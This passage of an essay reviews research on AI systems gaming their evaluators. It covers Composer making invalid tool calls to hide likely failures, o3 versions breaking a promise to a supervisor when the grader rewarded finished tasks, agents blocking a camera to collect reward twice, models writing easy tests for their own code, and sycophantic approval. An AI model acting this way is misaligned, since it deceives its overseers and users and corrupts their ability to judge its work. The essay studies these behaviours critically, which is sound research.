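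The episode is good evidence that approval from real users can favour a model that serves them badly. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with the thumbs signal removed. OpenAI's account also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's preferences, since many people may have liked agreement from the start.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the software company Cursor, describes a much faster loop. Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from users' responses, and the company can release a new version every five hours. Composer has to call software tools to edit files or run commands. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which kept those failures from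 counting against it.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward. Both tricks resemble the behaviour of the gridworld agent that avoided its parents so that it never had to hear "doctor". Composer could keep unfavourable evidence out of the record without changing or deceiving its users.

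Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, so each exploit effectively becomes a bug report. This is convincing for broken tool calls, which irritate programmers, but less so for exploits whose results users enjoy, as many of ChatGPT's users seemed to.

Ratings of real conversations support this doubt. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead to actions that did not fit the user's values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

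In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier answer. Training on either signal could therefore reinforce risky behaviour. The study does not show that this happened in Claude, and some users may want to defer to an assistant. But a few people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things such as "it wasn't me", so their initial approval would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

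### Whom the model is trying to please

The evidence so far concerns particular exploits. A more general worry is that training teaches a model to pursue whatever its *grader* (the process that scores its answers) rewards. Such a model is hard to recognize because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two possibilities by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other learns the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the grader influences the model more than users do.

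The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

In another test, which was about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

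| What the model had learned about the grader | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives a simpler example. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

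Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

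The main evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also change more than the intended beliefs, although that alone would not obviously make later versions favour the grader more.

In the promise test, the late version deceived a supervisor to satisfy the grader, but it had no opportunity to change what the grader rewarded. The results are still relevant to influence because a model that does whatever its grader rewards would gain by making the grader reward something easier, whereas a model committed to its developers' intentions would not. These experiments do not address whether o3 would have acted on that motive.

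### Changing the evaluator without trying to

A system can also change its evaluators without benefiting from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a language model learns people's opinions, repeats them back, and then learns from the opinions it has reinforced.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 users are trying to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to a language model, which learns from what all the users believe. The language model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the language model's belief a weight of λ₂. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they told it. After one trip to the language model and back, the users' combined confidence returns multiplied by

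(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if and only if this product is at most 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1. If it is 1.1, 50 round trips multiply the confidence from early beliefs by about 117, and early errors overwhelm the new measurements. If it is 0.9, only about 0.5% of that confidence remains after 50 trips.

They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized everyone's views, and on all four topics their opinions converged towards one end of the scale. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what could happen if people defer to AI but doesn't measure how much they do.

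Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real people had with ChatGPT's models through a website that gave access to them, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If new versions of the models reinforce what earlier users said, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the decline sped up at all three version changes they could study.

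The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these ideas fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active users, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

The data don't establish that the loop caused the declines. Checking for a sudden bend in the trend helps rule out gradual changes in who used the site, but not other changes on the same day. For instance, a new version may have handled some tasks better, which would alter what people used it for. A narrower range of messages also doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments. Even a clear causal result would show only that the models had changed people, because nothing in the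 study rewarded a model for doing so.

### Longer horizons and broken links

The theory predicts that a system will exploit its influence more if training counts rewards further into the future. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The task ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both in and collect the reward twice.

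The agent that optimized one step at a time, guided by an overseer's approval, pushed in one box as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. A designer with an unreliable overseer may therefore have to accept a horizon closer to the length at which agents start to cheat.

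Blocking the camera tampers with a sensor, and nobody has shown the same pattern for persuasion in long conversations. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to 10 steps with their simulated users and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result neither supports nor undermines the prediction. None of these experiments tests Carroll and colleagues' further prediction that influence can be worthwhile only within a middle range of horizons.

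There is stronger evidence that breaking the link between an action and later feedback reduces exploitation. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment where a language model wrote tests for its own program, both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether they broke this link. Models trained by either method tried writing very easy tests, but only those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning came to do so regularly. By writing the tests, the model influenced the standard for judging its later work, which is close to influencing a learned goal.

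The remedy fails if any part of the link remains, as in the loan experiment. Even cutting the link to later steps completely leaves exploits that need only one step. The programming model could still write code that detects each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user within one reply. Most of the failures with real users needed only one step, so a shorter horizon would probably not have prevented them.

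The theory also predicts that collecting feedback after the influence has taken effect will encourage more influence. The high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data fit this prediction, as does the advice experiment by Williams and colleagues, where users gave their ratings after acting on the advice. But neither study compared ratings from before and after the influence, so neither can show that the timing mattered.

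The prediction also needs qualifying, because delay has the opposite effect on many deceptions. A user told that a flight is booked may give a thumbs-up immediately, but not after arriving at the airport without a ticket. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing evaluators the simulated outcome of an AI system's advice before they rate it. That should help unless the system has also changed the evaluator's standards.

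This trade-off will matter more as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours between messages, so users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They will be better able to notice code that doesn't work, but by then the agent may already have influenced what they consider good enough.
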